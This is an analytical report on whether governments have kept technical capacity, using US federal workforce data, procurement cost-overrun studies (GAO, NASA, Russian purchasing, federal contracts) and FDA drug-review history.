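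The government lost working capacity months before its headcounts fell, because employees who took deferred resignation counted as staff until their official leaving date. Someone who stopped work in the spring could be counted until the winter, since those eligible to retire could leave officially as late as December 31. NASA's recorded staff loss doubled from 12% to 24% when OPM published one more month of data, for January 2026, and 95% of the additional departures were through the deferred resignation program. Eos had earlier listed NASA with slightly more staff on October 1, 2025 than a year before, using a number from the agency's plan for a government shutdown, although the same article reported that NASA had lost 4,890 people.

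Counts of job losses at "science agencies" also can't be read as counts of lost scientists and engineers. Government Executive (2026) reported the Partnership's figure of nearly 95,000 jobs lost at such agencies, which the Partnership gives as an 11.9% fall. Those numbers imply a starting workforce of about 800,000. The government has never had that many scientists and engineers (Futurism's highest figure is 281,000), so most of that workforce must have done other jobs.

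The records have also become harder for outsiders to use. In 2025 OPM moved dismissals for discipline or performance into an "other" category that also covers deaths, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* noted. Those dismissals had included many firings of probationary staff. OPM also withholds some details. The Department of Energy had 116 physical scientists with under a year's service in 2024 and apparently 12 in 2025, but OPM redacted the length of service of more than 200 of the department's employees in 2025. On December 1, 2026, OPM took two workforce dashboards offline while it reviewed how much to publish, according to Government Executive's *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (2026).

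### A calmer year, on average

Departures returned to about their usual rate in 2026, but Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found from OPM's monthly files that hiring remained below its usual rate. Agencies made about 76,000 permanent hires from January to August, a count that late records will probably raise to 82,000. The usual number for those months is 112,000. Hiring rose from about 7,000 a month in the first four months to between 11,000 and 13,000 a month from May onward. The permanent workforce shrank by about another 20,000 over the eight months.

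Some agencies and occupations have unusual shortfalls that the averages don't show. Treasury made about 200 permanent hires, compared with more than 6,000 in a usual year. The title of Haddad's article is literally true. In a normal year, the government would have hired nearly 300 food inspectors by August. The IRS lost 31% of its tax examiners in 2025 and then hired 822, all but one of them on temporary or fixed-term appointments. Of 118 large staff groups, each made up of one occupation at one agency, 65 were at least 10% smaller than in January 2025.

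These staff are mostly inspectors and examiners rather than engineers, but they do much of the work of enforcing rules. A government can have excellent scientists to write a safety standard and still fail to enforce it because nobody inspects for compliance.

Of the two dozen agencies that usually do most federal hiring, only the Justice Department and NASA hired at or above their usual level. NASA made almost five times its usual number of permanent hires. Some of these people may already have been working for NASA as contractors. SatNews' *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant* (2026) describes one such conversion as part of a strategic shift in the agency's workforce. Converting a contractor who keeps doing the same work raises the agency's headcount without adding to its knowledge. It may still be worthwhile if it makes the expert more likely to stay or gives the agency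 more control over the work.

Agencies had also refilled about 20,600 of the posts that people left through deferred resignation, according to Newhouse (2026), *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the findings and said the same analysis showed that about 85% of the departures had not been replaced. That could mean that most of the posts were unnecessary, or that hiring restrictions kept agencies from filling them. The 20,600 refilled posts are more informative, because the government paid people to leave and then decided it still needed their jobs done.

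### The administration's case

The administration set out to shrink the federal workforce and did so. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had expected about 300,000 departures in 2025 and wanted one hire for every four people who left, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. OPM counted 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires. Carrying out the planned cuts itself shows a fair degree of state capacity. Kupor said he wanted better value for taxpayers and hiring based on demonstrated skills, as Athrappully (2026) reported in *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015*.

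The largest losses at the science agencies were in administration, program management and program analysis, which fits the claim that the cuts removed overhead. But those agencies also lost thousands of engineers and scientists, and not all program managers are overhead, since some supervise the contractors who build the government's technology. Deferred resignation was also a poor way to remove waste because it did not distinguish good performers from bad ones. Moynihan and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spent over $10 billion paying people not to work.

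The administration's recruitment plans give it a stronger argument. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government for two years each. OPM and the Department of War (formerly Defense) followed it with the War Force, which is to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). OPM has also given agencies four new legal authorities to hire early-career staff directly, which should make hiring faster.

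These programs rightly target the federal IT workforce's shortage of young people, which had lasted at least a decade, but they are small. A thousand technologists would add a little over 1% to the 2017 IT workforce and equal about a tenth of the number of PhDs who left in 2025. A few hundred good AI engineers in the right offices could still matter more than thousands of average hires, but Tech Force members will leave after two years, perhaps just as they have learned how their agencies work.

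The share of federal employees under 30 has so far fallen, from 8.9% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2026, partly because agencies fired so many probationary staff. The private-sector share is over 19%. The government also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, long its main route into the civil service for people with graduate degrees. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that Kupor and the transportation secretary urged students at a Texas university in November 2026 to consider federal careers, while young people's interest was declining. The recruitment drive may still work, but by late 2026 the losses had already happened and most of the gains were still only targets.

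### Britain and Australia

Britain has been trying to fix a shortage of technical staff. Its National Audit Office reported in 2023 that digital, data and technology specialists made up about 4.5% of the civil service, compared with 8% to 12% in industry. The government has since set a goal of raising the civil service share to 10% by 2030. The British share is not directly comparable with the American one, though the two look similar, because Britain counts a wider range of jobs, including data scientists and designers.

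The British government has struggled to hire the specialists it wants. Its *State of digital government review* (2025) found that about half of government campaigns to recruit digital staff in 2024 had failed. Pay was a large part of the problem, as in the United States. Departments filled gaps with contractors, who cost about three times as much as civil servants doing equivalent work.

In Australia, much of the recent change has been in who employs the staff. A government audit found that in 2021–22 departments paid for the equivalent of about 54,000 full-time outside workers, more than a third as many as the public service itself employed. The Labor government elected in 2022 then moved thousands of these jobs in-house. The public service grew from about 159,000 people in June 2022 to about 185,000 two years later, but some of that growth came from hiring people to do work that outside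 workers had already been doing. The one-sixth rise in headcount therefore probably overstates the increase in capacity.

### Who advises the legislature?

OPM's figures cover the executive branch. Legislatures need technical staff too, since they set regulators' budgets and write the laws that regulators apply.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical subjects from 1972 to 1995. It employed about 140 people, cost around $22 million a year and published some 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, promising to shrink government. The following year they stopped funding the office and cut the staff of House committees by about a third. The cuts saved very little by federal standards and left the committees with fewer people who could question an agency or a company about how something worked.

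Congress has since rebuilt part of this capacity. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 with about 50 people, and it has grown to more than 100. That replaces most of the old office's headcount, but the team also audits federal science programs, so it can't spend all its time assessing new technologies. TechCongress, a nonprofit program, has placed technologists in congressional offices as temporary fellows since 2016. House committees never returned to their earlier size. Britain's Parliament and Germany's Bundestag set up technology offices around 1990, partly inspired by the old American office, and still have them.

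### What a headcount leaves out

Contractors are the largest group missing from OPM's data. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* explains that the data also exclude the intelligence agencies, the Postal Service and the staff of Congress and the courts. The political scientist Paul Light estimated that in 2015 about 3.7 million people worked under federal contracts, compared with about 2 million civil servants. Light had to infer this from spending, because nobody keeps a full count. The number of engineers on a government's payroll can therefore fall while it pays for more of them through contractors, or the reverse. Procurement shows most clearly how much a shortage of in-house experts affects results.

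Headcounts also leave out length of service. Stand Up For Science's press release put the experience lost with the STEM PhDs at 106,636 years. That gives some sense of scale, although the total counts every year equally, regardless of a person's expertise or performance. Long-serving staff were still leaving in 2026. Haddad found that they were quitting at about the rate of their previous peak in 2022, while retirements were lower, partly because so many of those eligible had already left.

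It also matters who leaves first. Moynihan and colleagues argue that a general offer to resign appeals most to people with marketable skills, who are confident of finding another job. This is plausible, but it is inferred from economic theory, not measured. PhDs left at a similar rate to everyone else, which is mild evidence against it if a doctorate is a reasonable sign of marketable skill. The most able people within any group may still have left first, but OPM's records can't show this because they don't include a usable measure of ability.

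Some of the lost skill may be recoverable. Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization* that many former employees who answered an academic exit survey felt forced out, and many would be willing to return. But knowledge of a particular agency's systems will fade, and people who say they would return might not accept the salary offered.

### Asking people who work with the agencies

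Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis tried to measure skill directly in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (2018). They scored each agency using a 2014 survey in which senior federal officials, both career staff and political appointees, rated the skill of the workforces at agencies they knew. The scores account for some raters being more generous than others.

Unlike the Worldwide Governance Indicators, these scores rate each agency separately, and the raters deal with the agencies in their work. The scores also reflect staff quality, which OPM's records cannot. An agency that replaced its best engineers with an equal number of poor ones would keep its headcount but should score lower.

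These ratings are still opinions. Officials may rate an agency highly because it is famous, or because they admire its mission or like its politics. They also judge skill against what they think the agency's job requires, and may not know what a new technology demands. Officials who don't understand machine learning, for example, may not mark an agency down for lacking expertise in it.

A single survey can rank agencies by skill, but it can't show whether skill is rising or falling. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *State Capacity and American Power* argues that federal capacity was already declining before 2025 and that the administration's changes made the decline worse. Checking this would require repeated skill ratings of the same agencies, which are now harder to get because many of the officials who would have given the "before" ratings have left. If the remaining officials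 gave lower scores, the workforce might have become less skilled, or the raters might be more unhappy.

Surveys of ordinary staff are also hard to compare over time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did not run its usual employee survey in 2025, and the Partnership for Public Service ran a substitute. At the Department of Health and Human Services, only 2.6% of respondents thought the department's political leaders motivated the workforce. But the Partnership had no staff lists to sample from and warns that its results are not directly comparable with OPM's earlier surveys, so the results show that morale was very low but not how far it had fallen.

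## What do procurement results say about government competence?

Procurement results show that competent buyers get noticeably better value for money, but they don't show whether governments are becoming more or less competent. The best-known figures are total cost overruns and delays on large projects, and these totals change mostly because projects enter and leave the count. A few studies provide better evidence by comparing buyers doing similar work, but none measures a trend.

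Purchasing is a useful test of government competence because it leaves records. A contract has a price, a delivery date and a history of amendments, so outsiders can judge results without relying on officials' opinions. Buying something complicated also takes much of the same knowledge as regulating it. Officials have to describe what the government needs, judge whether a bid is realistic, and notice when a contractor's progress reports are too optimistic. A buyer who doesn't understand the product will probably sign a contract that needs changing later, when only one supplier can do the work and can therefore charge more.

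### American weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the 24th in a yearly series on the Pentagon's costliest weapons. It covers 104 programs with a planned cost of over $2.4 trillion, of which 75 are "major defense acquisition programs". The estimated cost of the major programs rose by $51.8 billion in a year, or about 2%. The average time from a program's start to its first usable capability rose to just over 12 years. (Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) misread this figure in its headline. Twelve years is the whole duration, not the delay.)

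These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones. The set of programs changes every year, and GAO's previous review covered 79 major programs. HSToday's *DOD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster Increases Importance of Program Knowledge* reported that the estimated cost of the 85 major programs at the time grew by 4% between 2018 and 2019, but the growth came from decisions to order more weapons, including more than twice as many of one missile. The drop from 4% to 2% therefore doesn't mean that the Pentagon got better at controlling costs. Older reviews also emphasized a different measure. Rutherford's *GAO: Major Weapon Programs $296 Billion Over Budget, Less Than Last Year* reported growth since each program's original estimate, which isn't comparable to a one-year change.

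The delivery times are misleading in a less obvious way. The 43 major programs that had already delivered took 132 months on average, while 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take 149. This difference could arise without any slowdown, because slow programs spend longer in development and are therefore overrepresented in any snapshot of unfinished programs. Suppose half of new programs take 5 years and half take 15, for an average of 10. At any moment, three-quarters of the programs under way will be slow ones, and the average for all programs under way will be 12.5 years.

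Official figures can also make procurement look better than it is. In the 2026 review, only two programs postponed their delivery date by about a year or more, down from six the year before, but GAO found eight others that had postponed the tests or production decisions on which delivery depends. The Columbia-class submarine was officially six months late, although the Navy estimated that the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contract. Canceling a failed program counts as a saving. The estimated cost of the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle fell by 62% when the Army terminated it after more than seven years.

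GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the costliest weapon programs have consistently exceeded their cost and schedule estimates since 1990. These overruns are good evidence of a lasting weakness, but they don't show much about whether government competence is rising or falling.

### American spacecraft

GAO's reviews of NASA cover projects with a lifetime cost above $250 million, and add up how far those in development have exceeded their original plans. The totals seem to show a great improvement:

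| GAO review | Total cost overruns | Total delays |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $12 billion | 28 years |
| 2023 | $7.6 billion | 20.9 years |
| 2024 | $4.4 billion | 14.5 years |
| 2025 | $4.4 billion | 13.1 years |
| 2026 | $4.7 billion | 14.0 years |

Research Professional News' *Cost overruns and delays reach worst levels in more than a decade* reported the 2022 peak, which included the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope had already launched and was dropped from the next count. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes the following year's fall mainly to the removal of the Space Launch System rocket and its ground systems, which had accounted for $3.6 billion of overruns. The total fell by only $3.2 billion, so overruns on the other projects combined must have grown by about $0.4 billion.

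NASA's total overruns are about to fall again because projects are leaving the count. GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains that the Orion crew capsule flew in April 2026 and will leave the next count, along with about $3.5 billion of overruns. Two other departing projects account for over $600 million more. The total could therefore fall below $1 billion in 2027 without any change in how well NASA manages its projects.

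Most NASA projects avoid large cost overruns. Only three of the 18 in development went further over budget in the latest year, and two parts of the Artemis moon program caused 98% of the increase. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that most projects completed since 2009 had avoided significant overruns, and that three of the 53 it analyzed accounted for almost half of the total. These results suggest that NASA is good at building medium-sized science missions and bad at building very large, novel systems, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it has improved or declined at either. The effects of the 2025 staff losses, which 25 of 36 projects had already reported to GAO, may take years to appear in the overruns.

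### Government computers and British projects

GAO keeps a list of federal activities at high risk of waste and mismanagement, and added IT acquisition to it in 2015. To get an activity removed, agencies must meet five criteria, including having the capacity to fix the problem. By January 2025, agencies had yet to carry out 463 of the 1,881 IT recommendations GAO had made since 2010. That count measures how agencies respond to their auditor more than how well they buy software. Being on the list isn't much of a trend indicator either, since NASA's acquisition management has been on it for over three decades, through good years and bad.

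GAO's reports on aging federal systems are more informative because GAO tracks named systems. In 2019 it identified the ten critical systems most in need of modernization, aged 8 to 51 years. By early 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of them. That is slow, but GAO chose the ten because they were in bad shape, so they aren't representative of federal IT as a whole.

The share of IT spending that goes to running existing systems is a worse guide, because it can rise when an agency modernizes. An agency that rents cloud computing records the rent as a running cost, where it might once have bought its own servers as an investment. The share was over 75% in GAO's 2016 report and about 80% more recently, but these figures don't necessarily mean that old systems are crowding out new ones.

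Britain has published an annual report on its largest government projects since 2013. The first covered 191 projects with a combined lifetime cost of about £354 billion. By March 2025 there were 213 projects, costing nearly £1 trillion. Reviewers in central government rate each project green, amber or red according to how likely it is to succeed. The ratings are expert forecasts, not records of results, and the scale went from five grades to three in 2021. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, complained in 2016 that it lacked the clear and consistent data needed to measure performance.

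The same office's reports on individual programs are more useful for diagnosing problems. In January 2025 it found that a handful of large digital programs had together run about £3 billion, or 26%, over their original cost forecasts and fallen a combined 29 years behind schedule. It attributed this partly to a shortage of staff who understood both technology and contracts, which fits the recruitment problems described in Britain's review of digital government. But audits over-represent failure, so a higher overrun in a later sample wouldn't show that state capacity had declined.

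### What else causes an overrun

An overrun is the difference between a result and a plan, so an unrealistic plan produces an overrun even if everyone then does a good job. Some plans are unrealistic on purpose. *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (2013) models how overruns arise partly from strategic behavior. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of earlier work, lists more ordinary causes, including poor contract management, material shortages, price changes and inaccurate estimates, and cites Dutch researchers who did not think strategic behavior had a major impact. A government that started to budget honestly would report smaller overruns straight away, even if it managed its contractors no better.

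Agencies also replace their plans, which can make delays look smaller. NASA sets a new baseline when a project's development cost exceeds the existing baseline by 30% or more. Its quiet supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after the original date but only a year after the revised one. GAO calculates its NASA totals from the original dates, so this problem affects them less than most.

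Changes in a project's scope can hide a cost overrun or create one. The 2013 budget for Britain's High Speed 2 railway, about £43 billion in 2011 prices excluding trains, covered lines from London to Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. By 2024 the company building it expected the London to Birmingham section alone to cost £49–57 billion in 2019 prices. The government had canceled the rest of the network, so comparing the two totals greatly understates the overrun. Conversely, larger orders for aircraft carriers were among the main reasons for the latest increase in American weapons costs.

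A competent buyer may also have few suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. If prices rise as a result, the increase is evidence about competition policy, but only weak evidence about the skill of contract negotiators.

Perhaps the worst problem with judging competence by delays and overruns is that the most capable agencies take on the hardest work. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) found that, among federal agencies, staff rated competence highest at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and lowest at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice. But the two low-rated departments had smaller delays and overruns than the two high-rated agencies.

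### Comparing buyers of the same things

Procurement results are easier to compare when the purchases are equally hard for everyone. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analyzed 16 million Russian government purchases of standard goods from 2011 to 2016. It used the text of each contract to sort goods into narrow categories and compare prices for practically the same item.

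Procurement officers in Russia work with 5.2 organizations on average, and organizations often work with several officers. This overlap makes it possible to separate an officer's effect on prices from the organization's. If a hospital and a school both pay less when the same officer handles their purchases, the officer is probably the reason. Prices also fell sharply when an organization switched to a more effective officer.

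Officers and organizations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, in roughly equal shares. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would save about 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid low prices also tended to have fewer problems with delays, renegotiation and poor-quality goods, so their low prices did not simply reflect poor quality.

Corruption could instead explain why some buyers paid more, especially in Russia, but measures of it did little to predict which buyers did. An earlier version of *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of Italian purchasing that attributed 83% of waste to inefficiency and 17% to corruption.

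Best and colleagues also found that one policy could have very different effects depending on who carried it out. For part of each year, Russia gave a 15% advantage to bidders offering domestic goods. This preference cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers ran the auctions, because it drew in local firms that would otherwise have stayed away. It cut them by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter, who already attracted plenty of bidders. A government therefore can't safely assume that a rule copied from a more capable one will have the same result.

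A government that buys pencils cheaply may still be bad at buying missile-warning systems. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), by Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery, studies road resurfacing, which is somewhat closer to technical work. It compares resurfacing costs with survey answers from officials at American state highway departments and their contractors. States where reported reliance on consultants was one standard deviation greater had costs almost 20% higher, a difference of about $70,000 per lane-mile. One more bidder on a project was associated with costs about 8% lower.

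These are correlations. A state with difficult roads may need more consultants and also pay more per mile. Resurfacing is fairly simple work, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Still, the result is what one would expect if departments that lose their own engineers become worse at specifying and checking work.

### Using deaths to measure competence

Decarolis and colleagues studied complex purchases, using 122,533 federal contracts for services and construction awarded between 2010 and 2015 by 96 bureaus, the units that make up agencies. They measured a bureau's competence by how its staff rated the quality of their own unit's work in the government's employee survey. A simple comparison showed almost no benefit from competence, and comparing bureaus within the same agency showed only a small one. But more competent bureaus might still have been getting harder contracts, which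 would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

To deal with this, they needed something that changes a bureau's competence but has nothing to do with how hard its contracts are. They chose deaths among its employees. This is called an instrumental variable, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much deaths reduce competence. If at least one of the bureau's white-collar employees had died in the state where the contract was carried out, in the year of the award, the bureau's competence rating was 0.14 standard deviations lower than otherwise.
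2. Estimate how much the same deaths worsen contracts. Cost performance, which is the original price divided by the original price plus any overrun, was 0.06 standard deviations lower.
3. Divide the second number by the first. The answer is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43, or 0.47 before rounding. This is the improvement in cost performance, in standard deviations, from a one-standard-deviation rise in competence.

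Adding a second instrument, deaths of relatively young and well-paid staff anywhere in the bureau, gave estimates of 0.37 for cost and 0.36 for time. The simple comparisons had given at most 0.05 and 0.03. The larger estimates mean that one standard deviation more competence reduced cost overruns by 29% and delays by 23%.

The average contract in the sample was worth $531,700 and was meant to take 244 days, but it cost $891,600 and took 486 days, an overrun of about $360,000 and a delay of 242 days. A bureau one standard deviation more competent would reduce the overrun by 29%, or about $104,000, and the delay by 23%, or about 56 days. Most of these savings would come from the minority of contracts that go badly wrong. A typical contract would gain much less, because the median award was only $87,000 and about half of contracts had no overrun or delay.

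The method assumes that deaths affect contracts only through competence, which is open to doubt because a death is more likely in an office with more people. Sixty-two percent of contracts counted as having a death nearby, so the method may partly be comparing large offices with small ones. The main estimates control for a bureau's purchasing budget and experience, but not its headcount. If large offices handle harder contracts of a given type, the method would exaggerate the value of competence. An analysis that compared each bureau only with itself over time found no significant effect, but competence changed so little within bureaus that the analysis would probably have missed a real effect.

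A death also leaves an office short-handed, which could delay a contract even if the remaining staff are excellent. Decarolis and colleagues define competence broadly enough to include this effect. On that reading, their result partly estimates what happens when offices lose people they rely on, which makes it more relevant to recent American staff losses.

Cooperation predicted a bureau's competence rating better than either skills or incentives did. The finding is only suggestive, since all of these measures come from the same survey. But it is a reason to think hiring a few brilliant engineers into a badly run office may not achieve much.

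### The same officer under different presidents

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and matched over 15,000 procurement officers to the contracts they handled. They then compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under a president of the other party, rather than comparing offices.

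Cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun, when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. On the $531,700 contract above, that would be around $5,300. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and it appeared after both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions. Officers' workloads and types of contract did not change significantly, so lower morale is the most likely explanation. Surveys support this, as civil servants reported more effort when their own party held the White House.

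This effect is much smaller than the one from staff deaths, but more plausible, because procurement officers keep their knowledge when a new administration takes office. It also means that a government's purchasing can get slightly worse while its staff's skills stay the same.

The estimates in all three lines of research changed between versions of the papers. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* put the effect of misalignment at 8% of the average overrun in its working paper (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu 2021) and at 6% in the later version. The Russian study first attributed 60% of price variation to buyers, then 39%. Decarolis (2018) calculated that raising all federal bureaus to NASA's level would save 7.2 million days of delay over the period, and the 2020 version reduced this to 4.8 million. The direction of the effects stayed the same in each case, so competence probably matters,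 but it is unwise to rely on the exact amounts.

Even if the larger estimates are right, the effect of competence would be hard to detect in the published totals. A difference of one standard deviation in competence, which is a large gap between bureaus, changes overruns by 29%. NASA's total overruns fell by 63% between 2022 and 2024, mainly because three projects left the count. Even if NASA had become much less competent over those two years, the total could still have fallen by half.

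Closer supervision of contractors does not necessarily improve results. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) reproduces the abstract of a study of 262,857 federal projects. Officials actively oversee contractors' operations only if a project's budget exceeds a threshold, and the study used this rule to estimate the effect of oversight. Oversight increased delays by 6.1–13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4–1.6%, and the harm was greatest with contractors new to public work. An agency could therefore get worse results even as it hires more overseers and carries out more checks.

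### Vaccines and commercial spacecraft

The US government can also buy complicated things very well. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, spent well over $10 billion backing six COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Vaccines usually take many years to develop, but regulators authorized two of the six in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

The government did not design those vaccines, and in a sense it used money to get around its own limitations. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and it backed several technologies so that it didn't have to pick the winner. Under a $1.95 billion contract with Pfizer, it mostly left development to the company and promised to buy 100 million doses if regulators authorized them. Spending this way can make up for some lack of foresight.

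But Warp Speed also relied heavily on existing capacity. A former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline and an Army general experienced in logistics ran it. Federal scientists had spent years on the coronavirus research behind several of the vaccines, and they helped design the trials. The program drew on an office that had been funding emergency medicines since 2006, and on regulators who could assess trial data quickly. A government without these people could have spent the same money and got much less.

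Warp Speed performed worst where the work was closest to ordinary contract management. It aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. A contractor in Baltimore ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by contaminating them with ingredients from another vaccine. The program was still worth far more than it cost, so a missed target can be a poor guide to whether a purchase was worthwhile.

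NASA's commercial contracts were a more deliberate attempt to reduce the management NASA had to do. Under a traditional "cost-plus" contract, NASA pays a company's costs plus a fee and closely supervises the design. From 2006 it instead offered fixed payments for reaching milestones, first for cargo flights to the space station and later for crew flights. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that the same rocket would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, depending on how closely it followed its traditional methods.

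In 2014, NASA awarded SpaceX $2.6 billion and Boeing $4.2 billion to carry astronauts. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020, about three years late. Boeing didn't fly one until 2024, and it lost more than $2 billion on the program because it had to absorb its own overruns. GAO leaves the Commercial Crew Program out of the totals above because the program set no cost or schedule baseline. Moving work to fixed-price contracts can therefore improve an agency's record on overruns even when the contractor does badly.

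These contracts reduced the capacity NASA needed, but NASA still had to understand spacecraft. When thrusters on Boeing's capsule malfunctioned in 2024, Boeing argued that the capsule could still bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers examined the evidence and were not confident enough, so the capsule returned empty and the astronauts came back with SpaceX. If NASA had outsourced all its expertise, it would have had to rely on Boeing's judgment, and with only one supplier it would have had fewer options.

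Fixed prices also work less well when the product is less like anything that already exists. NASA is buying its lunar lander in much the same way, and GAO found that two key demonstrations, including the transfer of propellant, were already running more than a year late. Companies that can't estimate what the work will cost may refuse such contracts or charge heavily for the risk. For the most novel technologies, the government may have to share the risk and manage the work itself, which again requires people who understand it.

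## Have regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power kept up?

Established technical regulators have kept up fairly well with products that resemble earlier ones, but much less well with unfamiliar ones. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) roughly halved its approval time for new drugs. Flying became far safer over fifty years, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified the 737 MAX without understanding its new software. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a good safety record with existing reactors, but until recently it took years to approve a new design.

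Regulators are only partly responsible for these results. Approvals get faster if drug companies submit better applications, and accidents become rarer if engines become more reliable. Results can therefore be good even when the regulator is weak, or bad mostly because of a company's mistakes.

### Faster drug reviews

According to Olson (2002), the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug between 1980 and 1992. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained. The FDA blamed a shortage of reviewers (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*). In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay review fees that added to the FDA's existing budget, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return.

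The FDA spent the user fees largely on staff. It had 1,277 people reviewing new drugs in 1992 and 2,503 in 2004, according to its white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, and by then fees covered about half the cost of the reviews. The FDA also reports that median approval times fell from 22 months in 1992 to under 12 months in 1999.

The fee law probably helped shorten approval times, but they were already falling. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, gives a median of 29 months for 1987. If the decline from 29 months in 1987 to 22 in 1992 had continued at the same rate, approval times would have reached about 12 months by 1999 without the law. This is only a rough check because the two figures cover slightly different sets of products, but it shows that a simple before-and-after comparison may overstate the law's effect.

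Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) provide better evidence. They studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from fees. The effect can't be that large at every staffing level, because the 1,226 staff added by 2004 would then have cut reviews by 40 months, more than their original length. Still, the finding suggests the FDA was slow mainly because it was short of staff.

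Faster reviews made little difference to how soon patients got new drugs. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) found that the total time a drug took to reach the market had hardly changed. Discovery, testing and review together took more than a decade on average, and companies controlled most of that time. Later gains in speed came partly from Congress changing the rules. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of products had a special designation or used a faster route to approval.

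By 2020 the FDA was the fastest of six major regulators, according to *Changes in the Review Period of Drug Application and a Drug Lag*. Its median review took 244 days, compared with 306 in Canada and 426 in the European Union.

### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fee program had left reviewers with more work and less training, and that more of them were leaving. The program had also reduced the share of money available for the FDA's other activities. The rate at which companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons had recently risen, but withdrawals, like airliner crashes, are too rare to be a reliable guide. If the FDA approves 33 new drugs a year and 3% later prove unsafe, four years of approvals will lead to about four withdrawals on average. By chance alone, about one in nine such four-year periods would lead to seven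 or more.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the pattern remained after the researchers made corrections. This suggests that the deadlines, rather than the extra staff, did some harm.

Drugs in the FDA's "priority review" track were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. They also helped patients more, with a median benefit of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years, or about 64 days of full health, compared with less than three days for drugs that got a standard review. It makes sense to accept more uncertainty about a drug for a deadly disease, so the label changes don't necessarily show poor judgment. Tomas Philipson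 and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

The FDA is weaker at checking drugs once they are on sale. It often approves a product on condition that the manufacturer does further studies, and *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found hundreds of these behind schedule. The FDA is responsible for making sure companies finish them.

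### The FDA since the 2025 cuts

In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but promised to spare drug reviewers and inspectors. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, though the total often varies by more than that from year to year. The agency missed some deadlines. It told one company, KalVista, that a heavy workload and limited resources would delay its decision on a drug, which it then approved within a month.

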